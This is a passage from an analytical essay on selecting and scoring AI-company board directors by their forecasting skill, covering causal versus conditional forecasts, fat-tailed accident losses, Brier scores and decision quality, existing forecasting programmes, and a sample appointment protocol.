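Out of 1,000 models, the board delays 240, of which 160 are worrying and 80 are ordinary. These cause 8.4 accidents on average, a rate of 3.5%. The board releases the other 760 on time, and they cause 11.2 accidents, a rate of about 1.5%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who knew nothing about a model would therefore give a 3.5% chance of an accident if the board delays the model and about 1.5% if it doesn't.

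The correct causal forecasts are 1.4% if the board delayed every model and 2.8% if it delayed none, so delaying halves the risk. A director who took the conditional forecasts as advice would wrongly conclude that delays more than double it. But only the conditional forecasts can be scored, because nobody sees what would have happened if the board had chosen differently.

One remedy is to ask about worrying and ordinary models separately. This gives the right answer here because worry is the only factor that affects both the delay and the risk. Real cases involve more factors. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to forecast one by one but feasible for an AI system. At least one forecasting company tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method also fails if the forecaster leaves out a factor that matters.

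Abaluck concedes that conditional forecasts can't show which action to take, but he still bases his tripwire on them because a regulation's effect depends so heavily on its details.

The Forecasting Research Institute plans to get around the missing outcomes by using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can replay a saved game many times to see how often, say, a war breaks out. They can then change one thing in the same saved game, such as an alliance, and repeat the replays. If war follows in 30% of 1,000 replays without the alliance and 20% of 1,000 with it, the alliance lowers the risk by ten percentage points, with a standard error of about two. Researchers can then score forecasters on how well they predicted the size of that effect.

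The institute wants to use the game to compare how well AI systems answer ordinary, conditional and causal questions. Forecasting the real world is harder than forecasting a game, so the results will be useful mainly if the gaps in performance between the three kinds of question are about the same in both. Nobody knows yet whether they are. A nominating committee could give people the same exercise, or use seed questions like the earlier one about retraining a model on harmful answers, which requires a causal forecast.

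### Taleb's objection about extreme losses

All the examples so far treat an accident as one event that does a known amount of harm. The essayist and former options trader Nassim Taleb objects that real accidents vary enormously in size, and that skill with yes-or-no questions does not help predict that size. He made part of this case with Tetlock in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), which distinguishes bets that pay a fixed amount from exposures whose losses can vary, and argues that most real exposures are of the second kind. The two later fell out over what this implies for forecasting tournaments.

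Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put the objection in mathematical form. Let P(x) be the chance that a loss exceeds x. The expected loss from accidents bigger than some threshold K is then

K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

A yes-or-no question about whether the loss will exceed K measures only P(K), the probability that it will. The integral covers how far the loss could exceed K, and it can be far larger than the rest.

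In a *Pareto distribution*, a standard model of extreme losses, P(x) falls in proportion to x^−α, so a small α means that huge losses are relatively common. If α is above 1, the formula comes to K × P(K) × α / (α − 1). Here are the results for a 1% chance of an accident costing more than $1 billion:

| α | Chance of more than $1 billion | Chance of more than $10 billion | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
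| 3 | 1% | 0.001% | $15 million |
| 2 | 1% | 0.01% | $20 million |
| 1.1 | 1% | 0.08% | $110 million |
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | Infinite |

Directors who believed in different rows of this table would all answer 1% to the yes-or-no question and get the same score. Taleb and colleagues put α well below 1 for pandemics, and say that the same applies to wars. (Real losses can't exceed everything there is to lose, so the true average is finite, but it then depends almost entirely on where that limit lies.)

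The probability of an accident and the expected loss from it can move in opposite directions. Suppose a new safeguard halves the chance of an accident costing more than $1 billion, from 2% to 1%, but makes the remaining accidents more severe, so their average cost rises from $2 billion to $20 billion. The expected loss rises from $40 million to $200 million. A forecaster who predicted the fall from 2% to 1% exactly would deserve a good score but might still recommend the wrong policy.

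Taleb and colleagues also distrust track records, because a record can look excellent until an extreme event happens. They say that the hedge funds with the best records were the most vulnerable in the crash of 2008. They also ask whether refining a forecast of conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any difference in practice. For most decisions it would not, but it would matter if the threshold for action lay between those numbers. For example, if the threshold is 16%, $100 billion is at stake and the true risk is 17%, someone who forecasts 15% loses an expected $1 billion by failing to act.

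### What Tetlock and colleagues replied

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers had already answered an earlier version of the objection in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022). They say their research never aimed to measure extreme risks. IARPA chose questions whose answers had roughly a 10% to 90% chance of being yes. They compare dismissing the results because they don't cover catastrophes to dismissing a 30% improvement in eyesight because people still can't see predators miles away.

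Their main argument treats a forecaster as an alarm. A more sensitive alarm catches more real threats but also goes off more often when there is none. Better forecasters get fewer false alarms for the same number of threats caught. To illustrate this they drew hypothetical curves, with accuracy roughly as in the tournaments:

| Share of real threats caught | False alarms, superforecasters | False alarms, regular forecasters |
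|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

The false-alarm percentages are shares of the harmless cases. How sensitive the alarm should be is a value judgment, which the researchers leave to policymakers. They consider their programme compatible with Taleb's because, in their view, he is arguing for a more sensitive alarm and they are trying to build a more accurate one.

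But the table also shows that this much extra skill helps less the more cautious an overseer has to be. If a board is content to catch half of the dangerous models, skilled forecasters halve the false alarms. If it insists on catching 99%, they reduce the false alarm rate only from 96% to 90%, and the board would stop nearly every model either way.

Tetlock and colleagues concede that their methods probably improve judgment less as events get rarer, and that nobody knows at what point the benefit stops. But they argue that society can't prepare fully for every imaginable catastrophe, so it has to decide which ones are plausible enough to act on, and that requires a judgment of probability, whether or not anyone states it. Without such a judgment, they say, any group with a frightening enough story could veto any technology, and they give genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider,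 a particle accelerator, as examples.

They ask what a prudent US president would have done in autumn 2019 if briefings had raised his estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, and whether knowing the briefers' track records would have made him more likely to act. The arithmetic supports them, since the change would newly justify any precaution that cost between 1% and 10% of the harm it would prevent, which is a wide range.

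Taleb is right that a good score on yes-or-no questions doesn't show that someone understands extreme losses, and Tetlock and his co-authors are right that an overseer can't avoid judging how likely such losses are. A committee can learn a little about whether candidates understand extreme losses by asking them for the chance of an AI accident costing more than $1 billion, more than $10 billion and more than $100 billion. Answers of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% imply that α is 1 and that the largest accidents dominate the expected loss. Answers of 1%, 0.01% and 0.0001% imply that the largest accidents hardly affect it. Nobody can score these answers soon, but the committee can ask candidates to explain them.

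### Values, independence and courage

Directors who agree on every probability can still vote differently. Suppose they all put the risk of the $100 billion accident at 1.5%, but the company would pay for only $20 billion of the harm. A delay costing $1 billion is then in the company's interest only if the risk is above 5%. A director who counts only the company's losses will vote to release the model, while one who counts everyone's losses will vote to delay it. Abaluck argues for outside regulation because companies don't bear the full cost of a catastrophe.

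Tests of decision-making don't detect this difference either. *Decision-Making Competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2020) defines competence by the principles in models of rational choice. Those principles concern how to pursue aims consistently, so a person with selfish aims can follow them perfectly.

A director's independence depends partly on whose losses affect them. Someone who owns shares that will jump in value when the model comes out has a personal reason to release it, however accurate their forecast. A committee can check shareholdings, past employers and hopes of future work much more easily than it can check values.

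Directors need courage to act on their conclusions. Tournament forecasters answer in private and nobody minds what they say, but a director may have to oppose a chief executive who can end their career. If a director's vote decides the matter each time, one who knows that the risk is exactly 1.5% but gives way in four meetings out of ten would cost an expected $2 billion over ten meetings. The pessimist who says 3% and always votes accordingly would cost nothing in the same meetings.

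The best available evidence of candidates' courage is what they did when they disagreed with an employer and what they lost as a result. A committee can ask for examples and speak to people who were there. This evidence is weak, since many good candidates have never faced such a test, and resigning over an imaginary danger shows as much courage as resigning over a real one.

### Why poor calibration still does damage

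Good values and courage don't help a director whose risk estimates are wrong. The overconfident forecaster described earlier says 5% when the true risk is 20%, and so votes for release although the threshold is 10%. If each delay costs $1 billion and would prevent an accident costing $10 billion, releasing 20 models with that risk leads to four accidents on average, at a cost of $40 billion, while delaying all 20 would cost $20 billion. A brave director would do more harm here than a timid one, by pushing harder for release.

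There is also a general link between the Brier score and the quality of decisions. Let t be the cost of a precaution as a share of the harm it would prevent, so that the precaution pays when the risk is above t. A director who says p when the truth is q makes a mistake only if t lies between p and q, and the mistake then costs the difference between q and t. Averaged over every value of t from 0 to 1, the expected cost is

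(p − q)² / 2

If decisions are spread evenly over all possible thresholds, the director's average loss per decision, as a share of the amount at stake, is half the amount by which the director's expected Brier penalty exceeds the ideal forecaster's. Someone with a better expected Brier score will therefore make better decisions on average. With $100 billion at stake and a true probability of 1.5%, the optimist who says 0.9% would lose an average of $1.8 million per decision, and the pessimist who says 3% would lose $11.3 million.

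The harms that overseers of AI risk worry about are very large compared with the cost of most precautions, so the thresholds they face aren't spread so evenly. If the thresholds were spread evenly between 0% and 2% instead, the optimist would lose $90 million per decision and the pessimist $62.5 million. The ranking reverses, although neither forecast has changed. A director who said 1.5% would lose nothing in either case.

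A committee could allow for this by scoring decisions instead of probabilities. It would set a threshold for each question in advance, such as 1%. With that threshold, a candidate would lose 0.01 points, representing the cost of the precaution, for every forecast above it, and 1 point for every forecast below it if the event then happened. This score would ignore errors that wouldn't have changed a decision, but luck would affect it badly when events are rare. On questions like the one about the $100 billion accident, the committee would need about 2,400 independent answers before the pessimist's advantage over the optimist reached two standard errors. It would have to use more common events, with thresholds nearer 20%, and assume that people who chose well on those would also choose well when the risk was 1%.

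## How much weight to give a score in an appointment

No study seems to have measured how well a forecasting score predicts the quality of a director's decisions. A committee therefore has good reason to choose a weight that would do little harm if the score turned out to be almost useless.

### What selection can gain

Suppose test scores and decision quality both follow a bell curve among potential directors. People in the top 20% on the test average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean score. If the correlation between the score and decision quality is r, their decision quality averages 1.4 × r standard deviations above the mean.

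If the correlation between score and decision quality is 0.3, the gain is 0.42 standard deviations, which moves the average appointee from the 50th percentile of decision quality to the 66th. If the correlation is 0.1, the gain is 0.14 standard deviations, and the average appointee is at the 56th percentile. Both correlations are assumptions, and 0.3 may be too high. If a score matters only because it predicts accuracy, and it does so as well as the best records in Himmelstein and colleagues' study (a correlation of 0.55), then accuracy would need a correlation of around 0.5 with decision quality for the score's own correlation to reach 0.3.

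If the correlation between candidates' scores and the quality of their decisions is 0.3, the higher scorer of two candidates is the better decision-maker 60% of the time. If it is 0.1, this falls to 53%. Picking the top scorer from a shortlist of five, rather than picking at random, improves decision quality by an average of 0.35 standard deviations at the higher correlation and 0.12 at the lower.

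### Four uses of a score

The committee could set a minimum score and ignore differences above it. This table compares a low minimum with a very high one under the same assumptions.

| Rule | Average gain if the correlation is 0.3 | Average gain if it is 0.1 | Best fifth of decision-makers rejected if it is 0.3 | Best fifth rejected if it is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the lowest-scoring 20% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 10% | 16% |
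| Keep only the highest-scoring 20% | 0.42 | 0.14 | 67% | 76% |

A high minimum score would reject most of the best decision-makers even if the correlation between scores and decision quality were 0.3. A low minimum would reject few good candidates, though its benefit would also be small. To justify one, the committee only needs evidence that very poor scorers tend to make poor directors. Many of the good candidates rejected by a low minimum would never have practised stating probabilities. A few hours of training can greatly improve a calibration score, so the committee should offer every candidate the same practice before the test.

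Alternatively, the committee could treat the score as one factor among several. Suppose its other evidence, such as interviews and references, correlates at 0.3 with decision quality and at 0.2 with the forecasting score. The committee puts the score and the other evidence on the same scale, adds them using the weights below, and picks from the top 20%.

| Weight on the forecasting score | Gain if its correlation with decision quality is 0.3 | Gain if it is 0.1 |
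|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| One quarter | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| One half | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| All | 0.42 | 0.14 |

A weight of one quarter looks safest. It captures most of the available gain if the score is a good guide and does almost no harm if the score is a bad one. With a weight of one half, the committee could do worse than with no test. Giving the score more weight makes sense if the other evidence is weaker than assumed here, as it may be when a committee relies on reputation. The people the test wrongly excluded would mostly be strong candidates who would otherwise have won narrowly.

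A third possibility is to reserve one or two seats for people with good forecasting records. This excludes few people, because everyone else can compete for the remaining seats, though on a board of three the reserved seat might displace the only machine-learning expert. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite research suggesting that a crowd's combined accuracy may depend more on its members' skill than on how their forecasts are collected or combined. But the committee would need evidence that the other directors will listen to the skilled forecaster. Suppose six directors put the risk of an accident at 2% and the forecaster says 9%. The average of all seven estimates is 3%, so a board that delays releases when the estimated risk is above 5% would go ahead, even if the forecaster is right.

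Finally, the company could start keeping a record after the director takes office. This excludes nobody from appointment and doesn't require a test that predicts performance years ahead, but it takes time. A director who answers 15 questions a quarter would answer 180 in a three-year term, about enough to detect someone who says 90% when the true probability is 70%, if the questions are independent. If the company used the record to decide on reappointment, it could wrongly remove a director after a run of bad luck, so it should compare directors only with colleagues who answered the same questions.

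### Organisations that already score forecasts

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. Staff who recommend a grant can add predictions to their write-up, such as a 70% chance that the recipient will have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date. They later mark each prediction true or false, and a personal dashboard shows them how well calibrated they are.

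*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022, of which 1,345 were due for scoring and 743 had been judged true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217, only slightly better than always saying 50%. Calibration was good, with miscalibration of only about 0.004, but discrimination was just 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. Staff spent only seconds or minutes on most forecasts, which may explain why they were better at judging their own uncertainty than at telling which grants would succeed. Predictions made with more than 90% confidence came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of them.

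Open Philanthropy hopes that the practice will improve its decisions, but these figures measure only the forecasts. Staff usually graded their own predictions, and ungraded predictions may differ from graded ones. Someone who wants a grant approved also has a reason to sound confident, as a director would when arguing for a release.

GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, had results for 198 of the 660 forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023. It considered its score reasonable but thought its forecasting still needed a lot of work. At both organisations, fewer than a third of the forecasts had results when staff reviewed them, and results for a new director's forecasts would probably come in just as slowly.

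The British government runs a much larger programme called Cosmic Bazaar, a website where officials forecast world events and see how they rank for accuracy. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reports that 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries took part in its first year, using only public information. About 200 of them forecast regularly in any month. Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022), in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, count 19,000 forecasts by November 2021 and note that users are anonymous volunteers whose only reward is pride. Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters by 2023, according to INFER (2023), a forecasting programme that supports the US government.

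Cosmic Bazaar shows that a government can persuade many officials to accept scoring when the scores carry no penalty, but we don't know how the officials who stayed away would have scored. Outsiders also can't easily judge the programme's effect on decisions because the results are not public, as Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* points out.

The American experience was less encouraging. The intelligence agencies' prediction market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before its funding ended in 2020. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) draws on interviews with 25 national security professionals about why the market had so little influence. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited it.

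All of these programmes scored staff or volunteers, so they offer little evidence about scoring senior leaders. A company or regulator could be scoring its leaders' forecasts without publishing the results.

### How people behave when somebody scores them

A company that scores its directors can judge the outcome of their forecasts, the process behind them, or both. The Good Judgment Project tested these options in the fourth year of its tournament, with 1,850 participants and 137 questions over ten months. The researchers gave everyone in the main experiment the same training, then randomly assigned each person to be judged in one of these three ways.

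People in the outcome group were scored only on accuracy. Those in the process group were scored out of 100 on how they worked. Half of that score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of their written explanations. In the hybrid group, accuracy and process counted equally. The Brier scores below are for each group's average forecast, converted to the 0-to-1 scale.

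| Group | Brier score | How often an explanation led a reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.140 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.150 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.165 | 10.6% |

The outcome group's lead over the process group grew during the year. The differences were smaller among individuals, and the researchers could not distinguish the hybrid group from the outcome group. A separate group that nobody held accountable scored 0.205, but its members had joined by a different route and had no training, so the comparison is weak.

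People scored on process wrote more persuasive explanations, but readers who changed their forecasts gained about as much accuracy whichever group's explanation they read. A board should be wary of persuasive explanations, because it can easily mistake a persuasive director for an accurate one. Still, directors have to explain themselves to each other, and the hybrid system produced better explanations with little loss of accuracy. It seems the best fit for a board, although directors get far fewer clear answers to learn from than these forecasters did.

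Laboratory work suggests that process scores are of limited help on hard problems. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which holding people accountable for their process improved their judgment on simple tasks but not on complex ones. The choice of scorer also matters, because if a chief executive's staff grade a director's reasoning, the director may learn to reason like the chief executive. *Do the Right Thing* reports that accountable managers sometimes favour information that is acceptable to the people they answer to over the most accurate information.

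Scoring also gives people a reason to avoid hard questions. Open Philanthropy's long-range forecasts were about as accurate as its short-range ones, and Prieto suspects that staff made long-range forecasts only when the subject looked predictable. A director whose job depends on the score would have more reason to avoid hard questions than those staff, whose jobs were not at stake, so somebody else should choose the director's questions.

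A test may also drive good candidates away. One of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed thought that mid-level officials would fear numerical forecasts because "it would create accounts of where they were inaccurate". Eminent candidates have more reputation to lose. Suppose a committee picks the best of ten candidates using evidence that has a 0.3 correlation with decision quality, for a gain of 0.46 standard deviations. It then adds a forecasting test with the same correlation and gives it a weight of one quarter. If two typical candidates withdraw because of the test, the gain still rises to 0.51. If five withdraw, it falls to 0.42, and the committee would have done better without the test. The loss is greater if the best candidates are the most likely to withdraw. Keeping the scores private should reduce the number who withdraw, but nobody knows by how much.

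### Forecasting or asking good questions

A board that lacks skilled forecasters can buy forecasts. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the start-up Mantic supplies a large American company with scenarios for how regulation in its sector may develop, and has also worked for the British government. Human forecasters are available too. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* reports that the initiative's professional forecasters beat its crowd in 2024, and describes plans for them to work with subject experts. The board can also combine several forecasts, which usually improves accuracy.

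But few people read the American prediction market's many forecasts. Of the professionals Samotin and colleagues interviewed, 56% blamed a lack of interest, mainly among decision-makers, and many of them said that such a system needs a senior "champion" who asks for its results. One argued that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. A board that commissions forecasts therefore needs at least one director who wants them and can say which decision each one might change.

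The other directors need to know how to question a forecast. *Limits of Prediction*, an article on the CIA's website, urges analysts to educate the people who use their work. The officials Ciocca and colleagues interviewed wanted to know who had made a forecast, why those people were chosen, who wrote the question, and what evidence there was against the forecast. Nearly all of them thought an analyst who disagrees with the crowd's forecast should have to explain why. A board could follow the same rule. If it commissions a forecast that puts the chance of a serious accident at 12% and decides to act as though the chance were 3%, the minutes should record the reason.

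A committee can test in an hour how well candidates question a forecast. It could plant several faults in a report that puts the chance of a serious security breach at 2% if a company releases a model, then give the report to candidates. For example, the question might count only breaches that the company discloses, the forecasters might have assumed a safeguard that doesn't exist yet, and the report might give no figure for a delayed release. Candidates would list the faults and say what they would ask the report's supplier.

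Every director seems to need the ability to question forecasts, but one or two skilled forecasters are probably enough for a board. The board should have at least one because outside forecasters may not be allowed to see the company's secrets, and there may be no time to consult them before an urgent decision.

### A sample protocol

The following protocol illustrates how a committee might fill one board seat over about six months, from a shortlist of five to ten people. No organisation has tested it as a whole.

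| Step | What the committee does | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Weight | Before seeing any names, gives the forecasting results a quarter of the total weight and sets no minimum score. | Judgment, since the correlations behind the arithmetic are assumptions |
| 2. Disclosure | Has candidates declare all their forecasting accounts and financial interests. Counts an existing record only if at least 100 questions have resolved. | Evidence that records predict later accuracy; judgment for the rest |
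| 3. Seed questions | Asks for ranges on 20 unpublished quantities about AI safety, after the same practice session for everyone. | Evidence from expert panels, though not from boards |
| 4. Forecasts | Asks 40 yes-or-no questions that resolve within three months, spread over at least eight unrelated subjects. At least half concern incidents, company conduct or regulation. | Evidence that such answers predict accuracy; judgment for the mix of subjects |
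| 5. Supervision | Holds steps 3 and 4 in one room on one day, without phones or AI, because AI systems now forecast about as well as many skilled people. | Judgment |
| 6. Baseline | Compares every candidate with "no change", with the existing trend, and with five proven outside forecasters who take the same test. | Evidence that the simple rules are hard to beat |
| 7. Questioning | Gives the exercise with the faulty report, and interviews candidates about their values, their independence and past disagreements with employers. | Judgment |
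| 8. Review | Has the new director answer 15 questions a quarter, set and graded by outsiders, half for accuracy and half for reasoning. Reviews the private record after three years, alongside the director's other work. | Evidence from tournament volunteers; judgment for the review date |

The mix of subjects in step 4 makes the questions harder to write. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* notes that organizers of the US intelligence tournaments chose questions that were easy to write and resolve over ones more relevant to policy. A committee that did the same would test its candidates mostly on questions about benchmark scores.

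Sixty answers are too few to rank candidates of similar ability, so the committee should treat small differences in score as ties. Candidates with no existing forecasting record should not be penalized for that, and their test results can count for the full quarter of the weight.

The three-year review should cover the protocol as well as the director. Outsiders who haven't seen the forecasting scores could rate each director's decisions, and the companies using the protocol could check whether the ratings correlate with the scores. They would need about 85 directors for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and about 780 for a correlation of 0.1. No single board can collect data on that many directors, so companies and regulators would have to pool their results.
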